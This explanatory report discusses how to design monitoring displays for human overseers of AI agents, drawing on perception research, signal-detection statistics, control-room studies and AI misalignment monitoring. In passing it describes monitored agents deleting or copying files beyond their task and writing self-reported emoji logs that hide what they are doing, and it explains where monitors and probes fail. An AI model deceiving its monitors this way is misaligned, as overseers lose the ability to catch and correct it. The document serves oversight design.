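# Designing monitoring displays for people who oversee AI systems

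## The overseer's task, the available signals and the measures of success

A monitoring display is a screen that a person, the overseer, uses to follow what an AI system is doing, notice when it goes wrong and decide whether and how to step in. Overseers seldom watch the behaviour itself. A company may run thousands of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and nobody can read along with all of them. Overseers instead see a chart, a score, a coloured line of text, an alert or a summary. The design of these displays draws on research into visual perception, decades of experience with automation in aviation, nuclear power and industry, and recent research on AI oversight.

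*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harmful events rarer and less severe. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An amendment has moved the start of the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

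### Who watches, and what they decide

Overseers are usually either experts in the task, who can tell whether an output is right, or people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Several overseers often share the work. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong finding in one patient's report, a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The radiologist needs to see the scan with the suspect region marked, while the safety officer needs error rates over time.

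Whatever their role, overseers use the display to decide whether to ignore what it shows, look closer, stop the system, or report the matter to someone else.

Overseers usually respond to an alert by looking closer, because an alert alone proves very little. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes an automated check on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when, for example, it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it does not establish that the agent acted against instructions. The documentation warns that the check can miss problems and flag legitimate work. It recommends sending the agent no further actions, keeping the records, and having the responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Labeling such a flag "misaligned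 agent" on a display would therefore overstate the result of the check.

The overseer also needs to see the limits of stopping an agent. OpenAI's check runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before any flag appears, and a stop does not undo it. The field in the alert record that reports a pause confirms only that the system registered a block, and OpenAI tells developers to look at their own task records to find out whether execution ended. Developers also have no general way to resume a conversation that the check has stopped. For its own research, the company has built a separate system to track and halt model workloads, and OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

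Reporting passes a problem to people with more time or more authority. In the hospital, the radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake tells the developers, who can retrain the tool. A report can also go outside the organisation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting in ways its developers did not intend. The document also disclosed six cases from the previous six months.

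The overseer makes these decisions either during live monitoring or in later review. In live monitoring the overseer has seconds to minutes to interrupt harm in progress. The 35 seconds that OpenAI quotes start only at the decision, so they exclude the time the monitor takes to raise an alert and the time the person takes to notice and understand it. Later review takes hours to days, covers many runs at once, and aims to prevent the next failure through retraining, a new rule or a better monitor. It can also find problems that nobody had thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method in which reasoning models search real conversations for misbehaviour by examining how users responded. A reviewer with a day available can read the conversations behind such a finding, but a live overseer usually doesn't have time, so a display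 that suits one may not suit the other.

### The signals

The simplest data to display is telemetry, the measurements logged while a system runs, such as tool calls, errors, cost and time. Telemetry is factual and easy to collect, but it needs interpretation. An agent that makes 400 tool calls when other agents make 20 may be stuck, copying a database or working on a larger task.

An anomaly score combines such comparisons into a single measure of how far behaviour departs from what is usual or expected. Unusual behaviour is often harmless, and an agent that misbehaves in a common way will score low.

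Probe scores come from a language model's activations, the numerical values its artificial neurons take on while it works. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from these values. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest version with a toy model of three neurons. A researcher has the model process cats in many contexts and averages the activations, which gives, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space. To apply the probe, the researcher measures how closely the model's current activations line up with that "cat direction". A deception probe works the same way, with examples of deceptive text in place of cats. Its score measures resemblance to those examples, which may not amount to deception in a new setting.

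A trace is a record of an agent's plan, reasoning text and actions, shown to the person overseeing it. It is the most detailed signal and the slowest to read. Its logged commands are stronger evidence than its reasoning text, because they record what happened, while the reasoning text is output from the model under suspicion.

Interpretability results are attempts to explain what a model's internal activity represents. Willison (2025) reports a finding by the AI company Anthropic about "features", which are recurring patterns of activity inside a model. One feature becomes active at the eyes of a face drawn in typed characters, at eyes in SVG (a format that describes pictures in code), and at eyes in prose in several languages. The features also depend on context. The label "eyes" on a screen would therefore be a researcher's summary of when the pattern occurs, and an overseer who sees only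 the label cannot tell how good the summary is.

Overseers increasingly receive these signals after automated systems have filtered them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages of the company's internal monitoring in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and the human response.

### The "visual cortex in the loop" proposal

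Most of the signals above reach people as text or numbers. A proposal called "visual cortex in the loop", after the part of the brain that processes sight, would turn them into pictures for live monitoring. It names five techniques:

- Emoji logs. Developers prompt or train a model to mark its output with small symbols for its current activity, such as a magnifying glass for searching, a warning sign for uncertainty and circling arrows for backtracking.
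- Probe-coloured tokens. The display colours each token, a word or piece of a word, by its probe score. Hue could carry one probe and saturation another. A chat interface of this kind, with a deception probe, already exists for the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B.
- Activations as images. An image generator turns the model's internal state into a picture, so that a dog appears when the model represents a dog.
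- Activations as video. A continuous stream of such pictures follows the model as it works, and one video could combine the streams of hundreds of agents on a project.
- Swarm views. Each agent is a moving particle with a colour for its state, and lines between the particles stand for their interactions.

The case for these displays rests on several premises. Weaker AI models that developers trust can probably do anything a person can do in a few minutes, so they could replace people in most live monitoring. People would still be worth employing where decisions are so rare and consequential that the cost of wages hardly matters, or where the weaker models are too easily fooled. In those cases, people read too slowly to follow text, but the visual system takes in more information, processes it in parallel and spots anomalies better.

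The proposal includes no measurements, so each of its premises still needs testing. The premise about reading speed is somewhat plausible. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. This shows that reading everything is a poor strategy, but not that a picture would have revealed the wrong grades.

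The premise about vision is weaker than it looks. People quickly spot one red dot among grey ones, but some earlier step has to identify which agent to mark in red. If the probe is wrong, the overseer spots the wrong dot just as quickly. Emoji logs have a further weakness because the monitored model writes them, so an agent that is copying files it should not touch can still print a magnifying glass. An image generator asked for a dog has to add a breed, a posture and a background, which need not correspond to anything in the activations. Testing whether any of the five techniques helps requires a definition of success.

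### Measuring detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a framework psychologists use for any judgement about whether something is present amid noise. Each case is either a real problem or harmless, and the monitor or person either flags it or does not. This gives four possible outcomes: a hit (a real problem, flagged), a miss (a real problem, not flagged), a false alarm (a harmless case, flagged) or a correct rejection (a harmless case, not flagged).

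The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A hit rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 10% gives a d′ of 2.56. Someone more reluctant to say "problem", with rates of 69% and 2%, gets 2.55, so the two are almost equally able to tell problems from harmless cases. A d′ of 0 means that the flags carry no information. The formula assumes that the evidence for harmless cases and for real problems follows two bell curves of equal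 width, and d′ is the distance between their centres. It can't be calculated when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily with few real problems. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms.

The overseer's daily work depends on two more quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are real problems, and a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

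| | Real problem | Harmless run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The monitor is very good, with a d′ of about 3.6, yet only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts are true, a predictive value of about 8%. With base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the predictive value is bH / (bH + (1 − b)F), and when b is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the predictive value only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 47%. Overall accuracy, the figure people look at first, is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 99.0% for this one.

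This problem often doesn't appear in laboratory studies, because experimenters need enough real targets to measure anything. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students search baggage images for knives, guns and other forbidden items with the help of a simulated detection system. Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images. The best version of the system was right 90% of the time. Its d′ of 2.56 was well below that of the monitor in the invented example, but its predictive value was 79%, because in every 100 images it gave 27 correct warnings and 7 false ones. Results from such studies about how people respond to alerts apply to agent monitoring only if people respond similarly when eleven alerts in twelve are false. People also find it harder to stay attentive when targets are rare, so whether they respond similarly needs to be tested.

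Zhou's study offers a useful measure of success, which compares the person and machine together with the machine alone. With simple two-way alarms, rather than the graded alerts Zhou also tested, the pair's d′ exceeded the system's by about 70% when the system was right 70% of the time, by 41% at 80%, and by only 11% at 90%. These figures are rough, with six participants at each level, but the decline is expected because a person can add less to a better monitor. The students could inspect every image, including those the system called safe. An overseer who sees only the 109 alerts cannot catch the tenth problem, so the monitor's hit rate limits what any display of those alerts can achieve. If the overseer recognises 80% of the true alerts, the pair finds about 7 of the 10 problems.

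### Automation bias and false confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of checking for oneself. It leads an overseer to act on a wrong alert, or to assume all is well because no alert has come. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people may rely on automated output so heavily that they fail to notice when it is wrong or unfair. They also note the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they hope it will decide better than human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

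Overseers are not necessarily biased when they follow a good monitor. In Zhou's interviews, students whose system was right 90% of the time were willing to take its advice, while those whose system was right 70% of the time felt they had to check every "safe" image. Both responses roughly matched the systems' accuracy. Problems begin when overseers rely on a monitor more than its reliability justifies, and a display can encourage this, for instance by showing a probe score to three decimal places. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of two obvious remedies, training overseers and adding confidence scores to a system's output, as inconsistent, though they also cite cases in which human operators caught automated errors.

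False confidence is a rise in the overseer's certainty without a matching rise in accuracy. Suppose overseers judge 70% of traces correctly and are on average 70% sure. A new display with a coloured summary raises their certainty to 85% but leaves their accuracy at 70%. They will like the display and inspect traces closely less often. Evaluators who ask only whether users found the display helpful would count this as a success, so they also have to record a confidence rating with each judgement and compare it with whether the judgement was correct.

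### What a display can change

Even a perfect display would not make oversight effective by itself. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, lists four conditions that the overseer must meet. The first is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and the situation to recognise a risk. The second is causal power, the means to do something about that risk. The third is self-control, which fatigue, for example, takes away. The fourth is fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly.

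A display most directly affects the overseer's epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring side of oversight into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Layout, colour and alerts mainly affect detection. Labels, explanations and feedback on past cases help with interpretation, as does training. Availability depends largely on what the engineers chose to log, because a display cannot show a tool call that the system never recorded.

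A display can do little to increase an overseer's causal power. It can put the stop control next to the evidence and show whether a stop has taken effect, but it cannot give a junior analyst permission to halt an expensive job. When the overseer lacks that authority, a detailed dashboard may do harm because it supports what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of human control, in which the overseer is responsible but cannot prevent anything.

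Display design affects an overseer's self-control and intentions indirectly. Fewer pointless alerts leave the overseer less tired. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear statement of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. An interface can provide some of each. But if the employer sets productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output, the overseer has a reason to accept it without checking, however well the display is designed.

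## Choosing charts for scores over time and across many agents

An overseer may want to know whether one agent's anomaly score is high, whether it has changed since this morning, which of a hundred agents differs from the rest, or how a group is doing on average. The designer's main decision is which encoding to use, and no encoding is best for all of these questions. An encoding is the rule that turns a value into something visible, such as the height of a dot, the length of a bar or the darkness of a square.

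People who monitor data also ask different questions from people who analyse it. In *Toward a Taxonomy for Adaptive Data Visualization in Analytics Applications*, 14 participants described 45 tasks, 26 for monitoring and 19 for analysis. The analysis tasks involved significantly more small steps, such as looking up a value or calculating a new one. The paper recommends that charts for monitoring highlight anomalies, and that charts for both kinds of work make values easy to look up.

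### Reading and comparing single values

*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) reports the two experiments behind most advice on how to chart a value. In one, people looked at bar charts on which dots marked two bars or two segments of stacked bars, and judged by eye what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They could compare the positions of the tops when both started from the same baseline, but only the lengths when the segments started at different heights. In the other experiment, people compared the slices of pie charts, which requires judging angles, and the same numbers drawn as bars. Each analysis used the answers of 51 people.

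Converted from the study's logarithmic scale, a typical error was about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. In the pie experiment it was about 2 points for bars and 4 for pies. Technical training made no detectable difference. Gross errors, of more than about 16 points, occurred 5.3 times as often with length as with position, and 7.3 times as often with angle. An overseer can tolerate an error of 3 points, but a gross misreading may determine whether anyone intervenes.

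In their full ranking, Cleveland and McGill put position on a common scale first and position on separate but identical scales second. Length, direction and angle tie for third, ahead of area, then volume and curvature, then shading and colour saturation. Their experiments tested only position, length and angle. The low rank of colour, which matters a good deal for monitoring displays, rested on theory and judgement.

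Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar experiment online with 50 people per chart and added pies and bubbles. People again judged position more accurately than length, though by a smaller margin. They judged angles no less accurately than lengths, but were less accurate with the areas of circles. Rectangles were as hard to judge as circles, and people did worst when comparing two squares, perhaps because they compare the sides instead of the areas. These results count against bubble charts and treemaps (which fill the screen with rectangles of different sizes) when the overseer needs to know how much more one agent costs than another.

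A dot or bar on a common scale is a good default for showing whether a value is high. Adding a frame that marks the maximum makes high scores easier to tell apart. By Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two lengths is proportional to the lengths, so bars for scores of 0.95 and 0.97, which differ by only 2%, look the same. Inside frames that end at 1, the empty gaps are 0.05 and 0.03, and one is visibly shorter. It also helps to put agents that the overseer has to compare next to each other, since *An experiment in graphical perception*, a follow-up to the 1984 work, found that the distance between two objects affects how accurately people compare them.

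The best encoding for spotting an outlier may differ from the best one for reading a value. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 105 people online using shapes without axes or gridlines. Position was the most accurate encoding for estimating a value, and area was among the worst. On the fitted curve, people read a square with 25% of the maximum area as about 56%. But when people saw a display for a tenth of a second and had to say whether it contained an outlier, area had the highest detection rate and length did only moderately well. Lee and colleagues warn that other cues in the images may have helped area, and each person did very few of these trials. Even so, a designer could reasonably use size to draw the eye to an agent and position to show its score.

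Later work gives two more reasons not to apply the ranking mechanically. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, then had them redraw the values from memory. The classic order did not hold even with two values. The number of values mattered about ten times as much as the encoding, and every encoding did worse with eight values than with four. Overseers also rely on memory when they compare two agents by clicking from one page to the other. Putting both agents on one screen will probably help them more than a better chart on each page.

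The other reason is that people differ in which charts they read best. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022) collected 130,800 judgements from 109 people. Ordinary bar charts were best on average, but 20–25% of people consistently did better with a stacked bar, pie or bubble chart. Differences between people (1.5 to 3 percentage points) were larger than differences between those three charts (1 to 1.5 points). For a team of five overseers, a quick test with those five may be more useful than an average from a hundred other people.

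### Averages, peaks and trends over time

A line chart is the usual way to show a score over time. The main alternative is the colour strip, a horizontal band of thin vertical stripes, one for each moment, coloured by the score. Strips are compact, so dozens fit on a screen.

Correll, Albers and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*, showed 74 online participants a year of daily sales from an invented company and asked which month had the highest average. Each person used either line charts or strips of coloured pixels, and had up to 20 seconds per chart. The single best day almost never fell in the correct month, so looking for the peak did not work. People with ordinary strips were right about 82% of the time. People with line charts did significantly worse, even after the experimenters excluded participants with very poor scores, all of whom had used lines. Shuffling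 the pixels within each month raised accuracy with strips to 91%.

Correll and colleagues explain this by perceptual averaging. The visual system blends colours over a region, much as squinting does, and shuffling brings the colours that need blending closer together. It doesn't seem to average the height of a line in the same way. People's estimates of a line's average are also biased towards the stretches where it varies most, so a short burst of erratic scores can skew an overseer's impression of the whole morning.

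The advantage of strips disappears when the question changes. Albers, Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization*, compared eight designs on six questions about similar data. Here are the percentages of correct answers for five designs and four of the questions:

| Which month had... | Line | Line with bars for monthly averages | Colour strip | Shuffled strip | Smoothed strip with outliers marked |
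|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the highest day | 87.5 | 93.0 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| the highest average | 47.7 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 77.7 | 52.3 |
| the most variation | 48.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 71.3 | 42.2 |
| the most outliers | 36.7 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 23.0 | 66.8 |

Guessing would score about 8%. Each figure comes from only eight people, so small differences mean little, but many of the differences here are large. Line charts beat strips by 28 points for finding the highest day but trailed them by 13 points for finding the highest monthly average. Neither matched a line chart with the monthly averages drawn on it. Box plots, which show each month's spread directly, reached 85% on variation. Only the design that marked outliers did at all well on the outlier task.

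If a designer knows that overseers need the hourly average or the number of unusual readings, the software should calculate and draw it. Plain strips are useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which stretch of time will matter, such as when someone reviews a long run afterward.

Lines are better than colour strips for showing whether a score has shifted. Witt and Warden (2021), in *Better sensitivity to linear and nonlinear trends with position than with color*, had 57 people judge whether noisy temperature series were rising or falling. Sensitivity (d′) was 18% lower with strips than with lines. When straight trends were drawn as lines, people also leaned towards answering "rising" whatever the data showed, but this may be because the series were about global temperature, which people may expect to rise. Asked afterwards, 60% found the strips more visually appealing. Asking overseers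 which monitoring chart looks better could therefore lead evaluators to choose one that makes shifts harder to detect.

Lines also seem to work well in small panels. Witt and Warden report that in an experiment by Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, people found the steepest fall among many small charts more accurately with lines than with strips. *Evaluation of Alternative Glyph Designs for Time Series Data*, which describes the experiment, used network monitoring as an example of the problem.

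None of these participants was overseeing AI agents. The results carry over if overseers ask the same questions about data with a similar shape. Sales and temperatures fluctuate constantly, while an agent's score may stay flat for hours and then jump, and such a jump is easier to see on either chart. Overseers may also have only one second to look at the chart, rather than 20 seconds.

### Scales and summaries that create or hide a problem

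A suitable chart can still mislead if its scale is wrong. Suppose one version of an agent has an average anomaly score of 0.20 and the next version has 0.22. In a bar chart whose axis runs from 0.19 to 0.23, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although the score is only 10% higher. People compare bars by length, so bars should start at zero. People read lines and dots by their position, so those charts can use an axis that starts elsewhere, provided it is clearly labelled.

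A full axis can also hide a problem. If the share of tool calls that fail rises from 0.2% to 2%, failures have become ten times as common, but a line on an axis from 0 to 100% rises by less than 2% of the chart's height. A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, makes the jump obvious. But it can't show zero, and readers who miss the labels will underestimate large differences.

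Charting software often stretches each panel to fit its own data. An agent whose score varies between 0.18 and 0.22 then looks as unstable as one that swings between 0.10 and 0.90. Colour strips have the same problem when each series is coloured relative to its own range, as Witt and Warden did. This is fine for judging direction but would make a quiet agent and a dangerous one look alike. A shared scale solves this but makes small changes in quiet agents hard to see. A designer who needs to compare agents and see small changes can show raw scores on a shared scale and add a separate chart of how far each agent has moved from its usual level.

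Live charts that rescale themselves are particularly confusing. When one agent's score spikes, the axis stretches and every other line drops towards the bottom, even if those agents' scores haven't changed. Fixing the axis range in advance avoids this.

Smoothing removes distracting noise, but it can also hide short events and delay the appearance of lasting changes. If a score arrives once a minute and jumps from 0.20 to 0.90 for two minutes before falling back, a ten-minute moving average never rises above 0.34. If the score stays at 0.90, the average needs five readings to pass 0.50. That delay hardly matters in a weekly review, but it can be too long for live monitoring. A faint line of raw readings behind the smoothed one keeps the spike visible.

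A rainbow scale, which runs through blue, green, yellow and red, can suggest boundaries that aren't in the data, because people see sudden steps where one hue gives way to the next. Two scores on either side of the change from green to yellow can look further apart than two scores within the green, even when they are closer in value. Yellow is also the brightest colour, so middling scores may stand out most. Cleveland and McGill left hue out of their ranking because it has no single order from small to large, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) also describes it as poorly suited to ordered quantities. A scale from light to dark in one hue keeps the order clear. Lee and colleagues found that people told shades apart best near white, so if the darkest shades stand for the most alarming scores, small differences between those scores will be hard to see.

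#### One failing agent among 100

Averaging scores across agents may be the easiest way to miss a problem. Suppose a company runs 100 agents whose anomaly scores vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.10. One agent then starts deleting files it should have left alone, and its score rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

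| Summary of the 100 scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.207 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95th percentile | about 0.36 | about 0.37 |
| Maximum | about 0.45 | 0.90 |

When one agent's score in a group of 100 rises by 0.70, the mean rises by only 0.007. If each score normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01 (0.10 divided by the square root of 100), so the rise is smaller than the line's usual variation. The 95th percentile, the level that 95 of the 100 agents stay below, also hardly moves. But the agent is now seven standard deviations above its usual score, and on a chart with one dot per agent, sorted by score, its dot is far above the rest.

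The mean is better at revealing a small shift across all agents. If a faulty update raises every agent's score by 0.05, that is only half a standard deviation for each agent, so no dot looks unusual, but it is five times the mean's ordinary variation. The maximum alone is also inadequate, because it grows with the number of agents. Among 1,000 harmless agents, the highest score would typically be about 0.52. A practical display therefore shows the mean over time alongside the individual agents' scores. It also leaves a visible gap for any agent that has stopped reporting.

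Real agents often share a model, a task or a server, so their scores rise and fall together. The mean then varies more than this calculation assumes, which makes a single failure even harder to detect.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

Many of the numbers on a monitoring display are estimates from limited data. If reviewers check 40 of an agent's runs and find problems in three, the observed rate is 7.5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 20%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. A display that shows only "7.5%" can make people think the rate is known more precisely than it is.

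The usual remedy is an error bar, a thin line through the value that marks a range, but error bars can stand for several different ranges. For the 100 agents above, a standard deviation bar would extend 0.10 either side of the mean and show how much the agents differ. A standard error bar would extend 0.01 and a 95% confidence interval about 0.02, and both show how precisely the mean is known. These narrower bars make the group look uniform even when one agent is at 0.90. Specialists often don't say which range they mean. Of 46 papers with charts of averages at a leading visualisation conference between 2010 and 2013, 22 had unlabelled error bars.

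Even a labelled error bar is easy to misread. Newman and Scholl (2012) found that when a bar chart shows an average, people think values just inside the bar are more likely than values just above it, although the two are equally far from the average. Showing the average as a dot avoids that cue. People also treat every value within an error bar as possible and every value outside it as ruled out. Many assume that two groups do not differ if their error bars overlap. But if two averages each have a standard error of 1 and lie 3 apart, their 95% intervals overlap even though the difference is statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.03). Belia and colleagues (2005) found that researchers who used error bars in their own work misjudged such comparisons badly.

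A chart can avoid a sharp cutoff at the ends of an uncertainty range by fading the colour gradually towards them, or by using a shape that is widest where values are most likely. In crowdsourced experiments, both designs brought people's judgements and certainty closer to what the statistics supported than bars with error bars did.

A quantile dot plot replaces the range with dots to count. It divides the probability into, say, 20 equal parts and shows one dot for each, so every dot stands for a 5% chance. In the example of three problems in 40 runs, the overseer may want to know how likely the true rate is to exceed 10%. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability is about 40%, so 8 of the 20 dots lie to the right of the 10% line. *When (ish) Is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) tested such plots with predicted bus arrivals and found a modest gain: the variance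 of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times lower than with smooth curves. People were also more confident in their estimates, so anyone adopting these plots for oversight should check that accuracy rises along with confidence.

Animated samples, also called hypothetical outcome plots, show one possible set of values after another. If version A of an agent has the higher failure rate in 14 frames out of 20, the viewer sees a 70% chance that A is worse. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these animations with error bars and violin plots (described above). People judged relationships between two or three quantities much more accurately with animation, but the three formats did about equally well for most questions about one quantity. Animation is better suited to reviewing two versions of an agent than to a live screen, where an overseer could easily mistake the movement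 between imaginary samples for a real change in the agent's behaviour.

These displays show only the uncertainty that someone has calculated. If a deception probe responds to something other than deception, a narrow interval makes its misleading score look more certain.

### Swarm views of many agents

No published experiment appears to have tested the particle swarms from the "visual cortex in the loop" proposal with people overseeing AI agents. Research on charts still gives some indication of which tasks a swarm would suit and which it wouldn't.

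A swarm layout would probably be poor for reading scores. These layouts usually place connected agents close together, so position, the most accurate encoding, shows who is working with whom, and only colour or size is left for the score. Effects such as pulsing or fading would make the colours even harder to read. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the typical error in judging a colour's saturation rose from about 15 to 22 percentage points when its brightness also varied.

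Spotting an odd agent is more promising, because a single large red particle among small grey ones should be easy to find. A second cue can help. *Visualization as a stimulus domain for vision science* describes an experiment in which people searched dozens of small items for the quarter of the display where one kind was missing. They did best when the missing kind differed from the rest in both shape and colour. (The next section covers symbols that carry several measures at once.) But once a monitor has flagged an agent to colour red, a sorted list with that agent at the top would work equally well.

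People can also see the average position of a set of dots at a glance. If each dot's position showed an agent's score, people could notice all the scores drifting together, but with many agents, a single failing one would barely change the average they see.

The swarm is worst at showing change over time. A particle shows only the present, so the overseer has to remember its position and colour from a minute ago, whereas a line chart keeps the history on the screen. Participants in McColeman and colleagues' study struggled to reproduce eight values after a quarter of a second, and a swarm may have hundreds.

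One advantage of swarms over sorted dots and lines is that they show interactions. If one agent writes a bad instruction into a shared file and five others follow it, the links between them may reveal the source. With several hundred agents, the links would become a tangle, so the overseer would need to start from one suspect agent and see only its connections.

An evaluator could test whether a swarm display helps by showing the same recorded runs to some overseers as a swarm and to others as a chart of sorted dots, then comparing hit rates, false-alarm rates and the time taken to find the failing agent. Until someone runs this test, designers have better evidence for using sorted dots to find an agent, a line to show its history, and a small network diagram to trace its contacts.

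## Showing several measures in one symbol: stars, faces and avatars

A dot on a chart shows one number, but an overseer may have several for each agent, such as how many tasks it has finished, how many tool calls have failed, its cost and its probe scores. With 50 agents, four measures make 200 numbers. One way to fit them on a screen is to draw a glyph for each agent, a small symbol whose parts each show a different measure.

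Glyphs save space, and a designer can place them in a grid, on a map or at the nodes of a diagram that shows which agents work together. The main argument for them, though, is that when several measures form one shape, a change in how they relate can alter the whole shape, and people may notice this before they read any single value. Psychologists call a visual property that the whole has but no single part does an emergent feature. For example, the tops of four equal bars form a straight line, and one taller bar breaks it.

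Merging measures into one glyph also makes each measure harder to read. An overseer may therefore find a glyph more useful for checking whether anything is wrong with an agent than for working out what is wrong.

### Stars and polygons

A star plot has one spoke for each measure, with the spokes evenly spaced around a centre. The length of each spoke shows the measure's value, and a line joining the tips forms a polygon. Some designs keep only the spokes or only the outline, and others fill the shape with colour.

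*Generating an integrated graphic display of the safety status* (Schaefer, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) is a patent for a polygon display for nuclear power plants. The software scales each measure by its reference value, the level expected under the current operating conditions. If every measure is at its reference value, all the corners are equally far from the centre and the polygon is regular. A fault pushes one or more corners in or out. The reference values change with conditions, so a reactor at half power, which needs less water, still produces a regular shape.

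An AI agent's normal level also depends on its work, so a designer who copies this display has to decide where the reference values come from. If the software uses each agent's own recent behaviour, an agent that has misbehaved steadily for a week will have a regular polygon.

#### Control-room experiments

In work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *An Empirical Examination of Evaluation Methods for Computer Generated Displays* (Petersen, Smith and colleagues, 1982) compared three displays of the same data. The displays were a nine-spoked star, a set of horizontal bars that extended left or right from a normal value, and a cluster of nine round meters. The data came from real test-reactor experiments, such as a loss of coolant. Five reactor operators and five engineers took part in the first experiment.

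Participants first saw each display for 5 milliseconds and reported whether anything was abnormal. The experimenters then lengthened the exposure in steps of 10 milliseconds until the participant judged 81 displays in a row correctly. People did better with the star and the bars than with the meters. The star did best across the first two experiments, although its lead over the bars in the first was not statistically significant.

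In the third experiment, people had to report where all the abnormal readings were. The order of the displays nearly reversed, and people did best with the meters. In the fourth, they heard the name of a measure, found it and reported its status. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three displays.

These results fit the idea that a distorted outline is better for detecting a fault than for locating it. But the numbers on all three displays also changed colour when a reading was abnormal, so some people may have noticed the red digits instead of the distorted outline. Two thirds of the displays in the first experiment showed a fault, a far higher proportion than an overseer of AI agents would normally see.

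Time pressure also affects which display works better. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992), 20 students learned to use four values to identify which of four states a simulated system was in. Half saw the values as digits and half as a polygon. The experimenters then set each student's time limits from their average speed at the end of training.

| Time allowed | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
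|---|---|---|
| No limit (training) | 98% | 93% |
| 100% of own average time | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |

The difference in training was not statistically significant, but the polygon group answered about twice as fast, so its time limits were shorter. At the tightest limit, the polygon group still did better, although it had about 0.6 seconds for each polygon and the other group had 0.9 seconds for the digits. When the values lay close to the boundary between two states, accuracy with the polygon fell at every time limit, whereas accuracy with digits fell only at the tightest one.

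An overseer of AI agents rarely has to decide in under a second. In live monitoring, polygons might help the overseer scan many agents quickly, if selecting an agent shows its numbers. Someone reviewing a doubtful run the next day has time to read the numbers and probably needs them.

#### Finding similar agents

Reviewers who have found one bad run often want to find others like it. *Kiviat Defense*, by Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues, tested a similar task with 40 people, using seven measures from cancer patients' records. Participants looked among 16 or 36 patients for the three most similar to a given one. They used filled stars, stars with spokes only, or parallel coordinates, where each patient is a line crossing seven parallel axes.

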